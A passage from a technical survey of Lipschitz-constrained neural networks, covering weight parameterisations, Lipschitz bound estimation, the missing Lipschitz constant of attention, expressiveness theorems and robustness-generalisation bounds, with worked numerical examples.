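For networks with activation functions, the evidence comes from experiments on small networks. Without the penalty, their MNIST network had a product bound of 187, and the steepest slope they could find between two inputs was 59. With the penalty, the figures were 5.69 and 5.18, so the bound exceeded the true constant by at most 10%. The singular values also clustered near the largest, as the theorem would suggest. A low constant alone would not show robustness, because rescaling the scores changes the constant without changing the predictions.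 But the penalised network also made far fewer errors under the strongest attacks they tried, and its test error was no higher.

In larger networks, a penalty on the product of Lipschitz constants can cause numerical problems. LiResNet, an earlier certified image network, estimates each block's constant by power iteration and adds the product to the loss. Hu and colleagues found that this occasionally overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs, so they had to train the network in slower 32-bit arithmetic.

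### Building the constraint into the weights

Parameterisation removes the trade-off between the penalty and the loss. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the network uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a formula whose result has norm at most 1 for any θ. The gradient passes back through Φ, so ordinary optimisers work unchanged. The table applies several choices of Φ from Brau and colleagues' tutorial to the example matrix, with A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

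| Method | W = Φ(θ) | Singular values of W | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖ | 1 and 0.33 | Power iteration |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) | θ·D^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and holds the row sums of the absolute values in θᵀθ | 1 and 0.33 | One matrix product |
| Björck | Rescale θ, then repeat θ ← θ(3I − θᵀθ)/2 | 1 and 1 | Several matrix products |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | 1 and 1 | A matrix inverse |
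| Skew exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | 1 and 1 | A long series |

AOL divides by exactly the spectral norm here only because both row sums are 45. Other matrices may have a spectral norm below 1 after rescaling, but never above it, so AOL doesn't need an estimate of the norm, which could be too low.

The Cayley and exponential formulas both turn the example into a rotation. The matrix A has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), since the diagonal entries of θ, 3 and 5, cancel. Cayley gives the rows (−15/17, 8/17) and (−8/17, −15/17), and the exponential gives a rotation by 4 radians. With an A this large, a short power series for the exponential would be badly wrong. Stopping at the fourth power would make the top-left entry 3.67 instead of −0.65.

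Two other designs constrain a whole layer, including its activation function. The convex potential layer (CPL), from the dynamical-systems paper by Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

Its derivative is the matrix I − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀSθ, where S is diagonal, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of θᵀSθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1, and the layer never lengthens a difference between two inputs. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x| and has steepness 1 everywhere except at the kink. The SLL layer,

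x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b),

uses AOL's row sums in place of the spectral norm and so needs no power iteration.

Image networks mostly use convolutions, in which a small grid of weights called a kernel slides over the image. A convolution is a linear map, but its full matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns for 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image. Limiting the kernel's length to 1 doesn't stop the convolution from enlarging its input. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.707, 0.707) has length 1 but makes a constant signal 1.41 times as large.

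Power iteration doesn't need a convolution's full matrix, because it only applies the convolution and its transpose. One way to make a convolution orthogonal uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. If the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, the transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, with a row for each channel. Applying the Cayley formula to each small matrix makes the whole convolution orthogonal, because the Fourier transform (suitably scaled) preserves length. The resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the network multiplies in frequency space and has to compute a transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) instead has to compute the exponential series by repeated convolution for every input.

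For ordinary matrices, W can be computed once, when training ends, and stored. During training, though, each layer must evaluate Φ in every forward pass and differentiate it in every backward pass. Fourier methods also benefit less from low-precision hardware. Hu and colleagues report that the complex numbers in BRONet, a recent Fourier-based network, take about as much memory as 64-bit numbers.

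### Updating weights along the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt has no Φ and no penalty. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimiser moves each one directly to another orthogonal matrix. An ordinary gradient step would not keep them orthogonal. For example, if W is the 2-by-2 identity, the gradient G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the step size η is 0.1, then W − ηG has singular values of 1.006 and 0.806, whereas those of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1. Without the running averages that the full optimiser adds, the LipNeXt update has two steps.

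1. Compute WᵀG and keep only its skew-symmetric part, S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.
2. Replace W by W · exp(−(η/2)·S), where exp is the series in the last row of the table.

In the example, S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the update rotates W by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees. Both singular values stay at 1.

The exponential takes little compute here because its argument is small. SOC has to exponentiate the whole parameter, but LipNeXt exponentiates a single update at a learning rate of around 0.001. Hu and colleagues stop the series at the squared term when the Frobenius norm of the argument is below 0.05, add up to two more terms as the norm grows to 1, and compute the full exponential only above 1. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The small errors accumulate, so the optimiser resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

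Averaging the current weights with those from K steps earlier could also steady training, but the average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero). The optimiser therefore returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the updates accumulated since then.

Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind that works directly on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions and passes information between pixels by shifting features. At every position, a fraction of the features moves one pixel left, equal fractions move right, up and down, and the rest stay in place. Shifting only rearranges the values, so it preserves their norm.

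Hu and colleagues prove that, when the kernel is small compared with the image, a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. For example, a kernel with two entries a and b multiplies a constant signal by a + b and an alternating signal by a − b. Both factors must be 1 or −1 to preserve length, so one entry must be zero. The size condition is necessary because the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length on a ring of four pixels, but practical kernels are small enough to meet it.

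A full LipNeXt block computes

σ(M · Rᵀ · shift(R(X + p)) + b),

where M and R are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, p is a learned number for each position, and σ takes the absolute value of some channels. Without the shift, Rᵀ and R would cancel. With it, R determines which combinations of features move, and this can differ from block to block.

In Hu and colleagues' timings on ImageNet, an epoch took 5.3 minutes for LiResNet with 51 million parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. A LipNeXt with one billion parameters, trained in 16-bit arithmetic, took 8.9 minutes. Training this way leaves the weights orthogonal only up to truncation and rounding errors. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline.

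### Tighter bounds for existing networks

None of these methods tightens the product bound for an existing ordinary network. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses a fact about activation functions that the product rule leaves out. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by u and its output by p, then p lies between 0 and u, so p(u − p) is never negative.

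The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its true constant is 1. Both of its weight matrices have norm √2, which makes the product bound 2. Suppose x changes by u and the two neurons' outputs change by p and q. Multiplying out confirms that

u² − (p − q)² = (u − p − q)² + 2p(u − p) + 2q(u − q).

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the change in the output, p − q, is at most as large as u. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1.

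LipSDP searches for the best proof of this type. It chooses a nonnegative weight for each neuron (both are 1 in the example) to minimise the ρ for which the weighted inequalities imply that the squared output change is at most ρ times the squared input change. The Lipschitz bound is √ρ. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and standard solvers can find its optimum.

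The bound can still be loose. If the second neuron were ReLU(x) instead of ReLU(x − 1), f would be zero everywhere, but LipSDP would still give 1 because it does not use the biases. The original theorem also allowed more general weights than one per neuron. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that later work found counterexamples to that version, and uses one weight per neuron.

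The main limitation is network size, because the matrix has a row for every neuron and the solving time grows with the cube of that number. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) timed LipSDP on fully connected networks with 16 to 64 neurons per layer and up to 64 layers, which is very small by current standards. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. EP-LipSDP, reviewed in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), turns the program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. Even so, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP remain much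 less scalable than the product bound.

ul Abdeen and colleagues tried to bring the program into the training of large networks by splitting it layer by layer. Each piece asks for the smallest τ such that τI − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, and the answer is the square of the layer's spectral norm. Multiplying the pieces together therefore gives the product bound again. They state that this equals the full LipSDP bound, but the two-neuron example contradicts the claim, since the full program gives 1 there and the product gives 2.

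To save more time, they check each layer's condition only within a small random subspace and say the bound then holds with high probability. But with 10 random directions in a layer of 1,000 inputs, a matrix can stretch one direction by several times the certified bound and still pass the check.

On an 18-layer ImageNet network, their method took 1,533 seconds and 5.4 gigabytes of memory and gave a bound of about 65,000. A competing method that solves LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem took 29,648 seconds and 117 gigabytes and gave a bound of about 53,000. Both bounds are far too large for a useful certificate.

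### Why attention has no finite constant

The composition rule needs a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer, and the standard attention layer does not have one. Attention is the central operation of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For each token in a sequence, represented as a list of numbers, it computes a weighted average over the whole sequence, with weights given by a softmax over dot products between tokens.

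Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite constant exists when the inputs are unbounded. Their proof is easiest to follow with tokens that are single numbers. The weight that token i gives to token j is then proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a learned number. If xᵢ = 0, all N tokens get the same weight, 1/N, and the slope of output i with respect to xᵢ is

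a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, s and −s, the slope is 2s²/3 + 1/3. It is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases. A small move of the first token away from zero shifts the softmax weight towards one of the distant tokens, and the farther away they are, the more the average moves.

If the tokens stay within a fixed range, the Lipschitz constant is finite, but it grows roughly with the square of the range. To get a constant that holds for all inputs, Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance. In the example, the weights become proportional to e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²). Tokens at ±10 then have almost no weight in the average for the token at zero, and the slope there is about 1. This change works only if the two learned matrices that transform the tokens before the comparison are the same,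 whereas standard attention learns them separately.

The new constant has a proven upper bound, but in the Euclidean norm this bound grows in proportion to √N · log N, where N is the sequence length. For one head (a single set of attention weights) with tokens that are single numbers, weight norms of 1 and a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 590. Making that layer provably 1-Lipschitz would mean dividing its output by about 590, which would make the output very small.

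LipsFormer, a 2023 design described by Brau and colleagues, replaces every component of a transformer that lacks a good bound. Scaled cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two tokens, replaces the dot product. This caps the scores, but dividing by a token's length makes them change sharply when the token is near zero, so a strict bound also needs a minimum value for that length. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread, has a similar flaw, because it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1). LipsFormer instead uses a version based on centring the numbers. It also puts weights on the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider such designs better suited to stabilising training.

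*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs an attention layer as a gradient-descent step, which is 1-Lipschitz if the step size is small enough for the range of the inputs. Each layer therefore needs a known range for the previous layer's outputs. The constant of 1 also applies only when one token changes and the rest of the sequence stays fixed. For changes to the rest of the sequence, the construction guarantees only a finite constant. An attacker who perturbs an image can change all the tokens at once, so the certificate formula for 1-Lipschitz networks does not apply directly.

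## Theorems on expressiveness: what a Lipschitz constraint rules out

A network built from the layers above has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever weights it learns. It therefore cannot represent some functions, and how much that matters depends on the task.

A Lipschitz constraint clearly limits expressiveness in regression, where the output has to match a target number. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) gives x² as an example of a function that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot approximate. Between x = 0 and x = 3, x² rises by 9, while a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 3, so the network's error is at least 3 at one of these points. Classification is different because only the order of the scores matters.

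### Dividing the scores by the constant

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that limits on what Lipschitz networks can represent weakened their robustness certificates. Béthune and colleagues answered with a scaling argument. Suppose g is an ordinary network with Lipschitz constant L. Then f = g/L is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order, so f and g make the same prediction for every input and therefore have the same accuracy and decision boundary.

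With ReLU, we can even do the division layer by layer. ReLU(cx) equals c·ReLU(x) for positive c, so we can divide each weight matrix by its norm, adjust the biases to match, and get the original scores times a constant. A norm constraint on every layer therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions. For example, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images) with randomly assigned labels until it reached 99.96% accuracy.

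None of this helps with certificates, because rescaling the scores leaves every certified radius unchanged. In classification, a Lipschitz constraint therefore limits the margins, and the useful question is how wide they can be.

### The signed distance function

For two classes and a fixed decision boundary, the signed distance function gives each input its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. If the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the function is 1 − ‖x‖, so its value is 1 at the centre and −1.5 at a point 2.5 from the centre.

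The signed distance function is 1-Lipschitz because moving a point changes its distance to the boundary by at most the length of the move. No 1-Lipschitz function with the same boundary can certify a larger radius at x. Any such function is zero at the boundary point nearest to x, so its absolute value at x is at most the distance between them. The certificate from the signed distance function is exact, because a step of that length towards the nearest boundary point reaches the boundary.

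Béthune and colleagues proved that this works for essentially any boundary, however complicated. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on the signed distance to a fourth-stage Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, and it learned the jagged outline. However, they note that the most accurate boundary is unknown, so nobody can write down its signed distance function in advance.

Brau and colleagues show that a score must have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere to be a signed distance. Where the gradient is shorter, the certificate underestimates the distance. An architecture therefore loses certified radius if it cannot be nonlinear while keeping its gradient length at 1, which is a problem for ReLU networks.

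### Why norm-constrained ReLU networks fall short

The absolute value is the signed distance function of the single point 0, up to sign, so it is about the simplest function with slope 1 and a bend. (It never changes sign, but any classifier with two boundary points needs the same shape shifted down.) A ReLU network computes it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer is a column with entries 1 and −1, and the second is a row with entries 1 and 1. Both have spectral norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. To bring this product down to 1, we have to halve the output, which also halves every certificate.

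Huster and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network does better when the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is the norm that matches maximum-norm perturbations. Their proof tracks the total of all changes in the slope along a line through the input space, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends.

1. A straight line with slope 1 has no changes and two end slopes of size 1, which makes 2.
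2. Applying ReLU never increases the quantity.
3. A linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm.
4. A network whose norms multiply to k can therefore reach at most 2k.
5. For |x| the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes are again 1 and 1, which makes 4. So k must be at least 2.

Each extra bend further lowers the certificate a ReLU network can give. In the eight-input example from the discussion of temperature, where the labels alternate between positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, a 1-Lipschitz function can give every input a certificate of 0.5 by zigzagging. If a ReLU network gives each input a certificate of c, its slope must reach −2c, then 2c, then −2c, so the quantity above is at least 12c. When the norms multiply to 1, that quantity cannot exceed 2, so c is at most 0.17, a third of what the 1-Lipschitz function achieves.

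Huster and colleagues extend their limit to Euclidean norms by claiming, incorrectly, that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest row sum. A column of two ones, for example, has spectral norm 1.41 and a largest row sum of 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proves the Euclidean case separately. It shows that a network is linear if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, the activation is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on one neuron at a time, and the network's single output has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Backpropagation through such layers cannot lengthen the gradient, so to keep its length at 1, every neuron that affects the output has to stay on the part of the activation with slope 1, which makes the network linear.

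The theorem concerns slopes of exactly 1, but a milder form of the problem appears in real training. Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, and its steepest slopes on the training images were closer to 8. As they tightened the constraint, more neurons stayed active on every image, about 10% in the worst case, and so added no nonlinearity.

### Sorting in place of ReLU

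Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation that splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length in the backward pass.

A network with MaxMin activation can compute the absolute value using weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer multiplies x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2)ᵀ. MaxMin sorts the result, larger value first, into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The second layer multiplies this by the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives |x|.

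They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, to any accuracy, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members and if, for any two inputs and any pair of values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some member takes those values. GroupSort networks meet the first condition because sorting the outputs of two networks placed side by side gives their maximum and minimum, and the second because a linear function can match any such pair of values.

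The proof also depends on the norm when it puts networks side by side. Stacking two matrices on top of each other leaves the largest row sum unchanged but can raise the spectral norm. For example, two stacked identity matrices have spectral norm √2. The theorem therefore bounds the row sums in every layer after the first, although it allows Euclidean distances between inputs. In 2019 it was an open question whether networks with spectral norm constraints and GroupSort are also universal, and those are the networks people use for Euclidean certificates.

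In toy experiments with spectral norm constraints, the sorting networks came much closer to their targets than ReLU networks did. Anil and colleagues trained networks to reproduce cone-shaped functions with slope 1, using an objective whose best possible value is 1. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU reached 0.46, MaxMin reached 0.72, and sorting each full layer reached 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU reached only 0.49 and MaxMin 0.88.

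### How much the norm matters

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the maximum norm, networks with a 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on one neuron at a time cannot approximate the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1 with an error below 1/2 − 1/(2d). The theorem also covers activations that go up and down, so even a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, as with the absolute value, is not enough. The bound is 0.25 for d = 2, and for large d it approaches 0.5, the worst-case error of always answering 1/2.

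The logical OR of d binary inputs, which is positive if at least one input is 1, illustrates the limitation. The function max(x) − ½ classifies every case correctly with a certificate of ½. In a linear score, the absolute values of the weights must sum to at most 1, so equal weights can be at most 1/d each. Turning on a single input then raises the score by only 1/d, and the best threshold gives a certificate of 1/(2d). Zhang and colleagues showed that adding layers with elementwise activations cannot improve on this. For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the certificate is about 0.0006.

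In the Euclidean norm, the same activation has no such problem with two inputs. Rotating the pair (x, y) by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back gives the pair's maximum and minimum. A rotation has spectral norm 1, but at 45 degrees its largest absolute row sum is 1.41, so the two rotations multiply the Lipschitz bound by 2 in the maximum norm.

The theorem does not apply to sorting activations, but MaxMin networks, which sort in groups of two, need to be deep. With ten layers or fewer, they cannot approximate the maximum of 784 inputs in this norm, however wide they are, and some logical functions need a depth proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work had used at most four layers, and they instead built networks that effectively sort a whole layer at once.

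### MaxMin with spectral norms, and ReLU with shortcuts

In the Euclidean setting, Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a function of one variable that no MaxMin network with weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 computes exactly. The function rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, and then rises again, so its graph looks like the letter N.

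MaxMin is an absolute value between two rotations, so the proof considers the first absolute value that acts nonlinearly. It folds the number line at some point, so two inputs equally far from the fold on opposite sides get the same value. If the folded neuron carries a fraction θ of the input's movement, two such inputs at distance δ are at most √(1 − θ²)·δ apart afterwards, and no later 1-Lipschitz layer can increase that distance. The N-shaped function, however, reduces a large distance δ by only 2. With θ = 0.1, the network keeps at most 99.5% of the distance, while the function keeps 99.8% at δ = 1,000. The same conflict arises for any θ > 0 once δ is large enough, so θ must be 0, which means there is no fold.

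This argument requires inputs that are arbitrarily far apart, but pixel values are bounded. For bounded inputs, the evidence is an experiment in which three-layer MaxMin networks failed to fit the function between −3 and 3. Prach and Lampert proposed the N-activation as an alternative, which has the same N shape with two trainable bends. They proved that it can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function with one input and one output. On image benchmarks, it raised certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 in seven of nine settings, by less than one percentage point each time. They conclude that lack of expressiveness may not be what limits these networks in practice.

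ReLU also recovers its expressive power if the layer has a shortcut, as in the convex potential layer. Murari and colleagues use layers of the form

x − τ·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ at most 1 and τ between 0 and 2.

Let the layer's input be a pair (u, v), set τ = 2 and b = 0, and let W be the row (−1, 1)/√2. The layer then adds ReLU(v − u) to the first number and subtracts it from the second, so (2, 5) becomes (5, 2), while (5, 2) is unchanged. The layer therefore computes MaxMin using ReLU and a W with spectral norm 1. Under the same two conditions as before, universal approximation also holds for Euclidean distances and spectral norms.

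This theorem does not bound the first matrix separately. It requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in practice. Murari and colleagues' second theorem covers networks with norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers. The approximation result still holds with a fixed width, and every layer has a simple norm limit.

| Result | Norm that limits the weights | Outputs |
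|---|---|---|
| ReLU needs norms multiplying to at least 2 for the absolute value | Largest row sum | One |
| Slope 1 everywhere forces a linear function, for increasing neuron-by-neuron activations | Spectral | One |
| GroupSort approximates every 1-Lipschitz function | Mixed norm in the first layer, largest row sum after it | One, or several in the maximum norm |
| Neuron-by-neuron activations cannot approximate the maximum | Largest row sum | One |
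| MaxMin cannot compute the N-shaped function, but the N-activation can | Spectral | One, with one input |
| ReLU with shortcuts approximates every 1-Lipschitz function | Spectral (first matrix free in the basic version) | One, with an extension to several |

Sources disagree about whether universal approximation is known for functions with several outputs. Brau and colleagues write that it is known only for functions with one output, whereas Murari and colleagues state an extension to several outputs, and Anil and colleagues state one for the maximum norm. The disagreement matters for image classifiers, which output ten or more scores.

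A universal architecture can get arbitrarily close to the signed distance function, and hence to the largest certificates for its boundary, but the theorems do not specify how large the network has to be. Prach and Lampert mention a result by Klas Leino (2023) that the function a 1-Lipschitz classifier must fit can be much more complicated than a simple robust classifier for the same data. For example, suppose an input is positive if both its coordinates are. The score min(x₁, x₂) has a single bend and the right boundary, but it gives the point (−3, −4) a certificate of only 4, while the nearest boundary point, the corner, is at distance 5. The graph of the true distance is curved around the corner, so a piecewise linear network needs many pieces to approximate it closely.

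### When the data set the limit

Even a perfect architecture would lose some accuracy under attack. Suppose each input is one number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean 1 for the positive class or −1 for the negative class. The classes overlap, so the best possible classifier, which predicts the sign, is right 84% of the time. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.5 can shift the class means to 0.5 and −0.5, and then no classifier is right more than 69% of the time. An attacker who can move them by 1 can make the two classes coincide, which reduces accuracy to 50%.

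Here robustness has a ceiling, but it does not trade off against accuracy, because the same classifier is best at every radius up to 1. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case where the two do conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.95, say, and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03 times the label and standard deviation 1. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. Averaging the weak features gives 99.9%, because the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

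An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can turn the weak features of one class into those of the other, while the strong feature barely moves. An attacked input whose strong feature is right then looks just like an ordinary input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. Those ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least 80% of them right. It therefore gets at least 80% of the matching attacked inputs wrong, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

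The conflict depends on the norm. The attack has Euclidean length 6, six times the length needed to bring the strong feature to zero. If the attacker is limited to a Euclidean length of just over 1, the classifier that relies on the strong feature is always wrong, while the one that averages the weak features is still right about 98% of the time.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), however, argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that in image benchmarks the distance between images of different classes is much larger than the perturbations attackers normally use. They concluded that a classifier based on the distance to each class could be both accurate and robust, and attributed the loss of accuracy in practice to training methods and poor generalisation. Huster and colleagues had already measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class,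 and for 95% of images it was at least 4.58 in the Euclidean norm and 0.392 in the maximum norm. A function that peaks at each image and falls to zero halfway to the nearest other class would certify those images at a Euclidean radius of 2.29, more than twice the largest benchmark radius.

Such a function memorises its examples, and Huster and colleagues expect it to generalise poorly. Large measured distances also don't establish that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because almost any two random points are far apart in high dimensions. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the distribution with 10,000 weak features, every pair will almost certainly be more than 4 apart in the maximum norm, far more than the attack size of 0.06, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that distribution. The better reason to side with Yang and colleagues on images is that people still recognise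 them after changes of the size that attackers use, which suggests that some function can do the same. This doesn't show that such a function can be learned from 50,000 examples.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a network needs to fit noisy labels smoothly. To fit n examples at all, roughly n parameters are enough. They proved that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

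√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors, with inputs scaled to have length about 1. A constant that does not grow with n and d therefore takes about n·d parameters, d times as many as fitting alone.

In high dimensions, a fixed L-Lipschitz function of a random input is nearly constant, typically varying by only about L/√d. The chance that it matches n random labels is about e^(−nd/L²), up to constants in the exponent. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so it is too small to contain one that fits unless p is at least about nd/L².

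Each step of the proof uses an assumption. The labels must contain noise, and the theorem doesn't cover a network that stops at the noise level instead of fitting the noise. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which makes Lipschitz functions nearly constant. The weights must stay within a reasonable range, since a single enormous parameter could store any number of labels in its digits.

At the usual certificate radii, the law requires far fewer parameters than certified image networks usually have, so it probably does not explain their low certified accuracy. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz score gives each of n randomly labelled examples a certificate of radius r, and each input value varies independently with standard deviation s. By the same reasoning, the network needs about n·r²/s² parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and s is about 0.25, so this is roughly 16,000 parameters for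 r = 36/255 and 800,000 for r = 1. Neighbouring pixels are similar, which lowers the requirement further.

Later papers questioned how universal the law is. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the inputs and obtained a lower bound of about √(n/p), without the factor d. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that enough parameters do not guarantee smoothness. In random features, a simplified model of a network, the fitted function stays sensitive however many parameters it has. Prach and Lampert set the law aside on practical grounds, because a certified classifier does not need to fit noise in its training labels and is judged on new data.

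## Theorems on generalisation: from bounded sensitivity to unseen data

A network's usefulness depends on its loss on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between that loss and the loss on the training data. A network that has memorised random labels for 50,000 images makes no training errors but does no better than chance on new images.

A Lipschitz bound can limit the generalisation gap in two ways. If the loss changes slowly as the input changes, a low loss at a training example implies a fairly low loss at every input near it. And if replacing one training example hardly changes the trained network, the network cannot have relied much on any single example, so it should do about as well on examples it has not seen. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) call the first property robustness and the second stability.

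A small Lipschitz constant with respect to the input and algorithmic stability do not imply each other. Suppose an algorithm outputs f(x) = x if its first training label is +1 and f(x) = −x otherwise. Both functions are 1-Lipschitz, but changing that label reverses every prediction. An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs f(x) = sin(1000x) is perfectly stable, but its predictions change sign between inputs about 0.003 apart.

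### Covering the inputs

Xu and Mannor cut the space of inputs and labels into K cells before looking at the data. Suppose that the loss never exceeds M and that, within any cell, the loss at a new point differs from the loss at a training example by at most ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, the gap is at most

ε + M · √((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof compares the test loss with the training loss in three steps.

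1. The test loss is a sum over cells, each contributing its probability times the average loss inside it.
2. Replace each cell's probability with the share of training examples that landed in it. This costs at most M times the total difference between shares and probabilities, which is the square-root term. The shares come close to the probabilities only when n is much larger than K.
3. Replace the average loss inside each cell with the loss at its training examples. This costs at most ε.

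If the loss is c-Lipschitz in the input and each cell has diameter γ, then ε is c·γ. Smaller cells reduce ε but increase K. The table uses a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, inputs with values between 0 and 1, cells of diameter at most 0.1, two labels, 50,000 examples and δ = 1%.

| Input dimension | Cells | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 450 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11,664 | 0.67 |
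| 4 | 320,000 | 3.1 |

The gap cannot exceed 1 here, so with these cells the bound is already useless in four dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so cutting each axis in half would give about 10^925 cells, and each would still have a diameter of 28.

Certificates can replace a Lipschitz loss in this argument. If every training example is more than γ from the decision boundary, the zero-one loss is constant on any cell of diameter γ that contains a training example, so ε is zero. When only some examples are that far away, the bound increases by the fraction that are not. For example, if 90% of the training images have a certificate larger than γ, the gap is at most 0.1 plus the square-root term.

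Xu and Mannor also applied the argument to neural networks. If cells are measured in the maximum norm, the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most α, and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, then a network with d layers has ε = α^d·γ, which does not depend on the number of neurons. They also proved that an algorithm generalises if and only if it has a weaker form of robustness, which compares average losses over whole test samples. This condition nearly restates generalisation, so it is no easier to check.

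They named the dependence on K as a weakness of their method. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) gives bounds that depend only on the training sample, and these bounds were exponentially better in simulations on common datasets. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that improving the square-root term leaves the role of ε unchanged, and uses local robustness to get tighter bounds. Still, no covering argument gives information about a region without training examples.

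### Zero-one error in 1-Lipschitz networks

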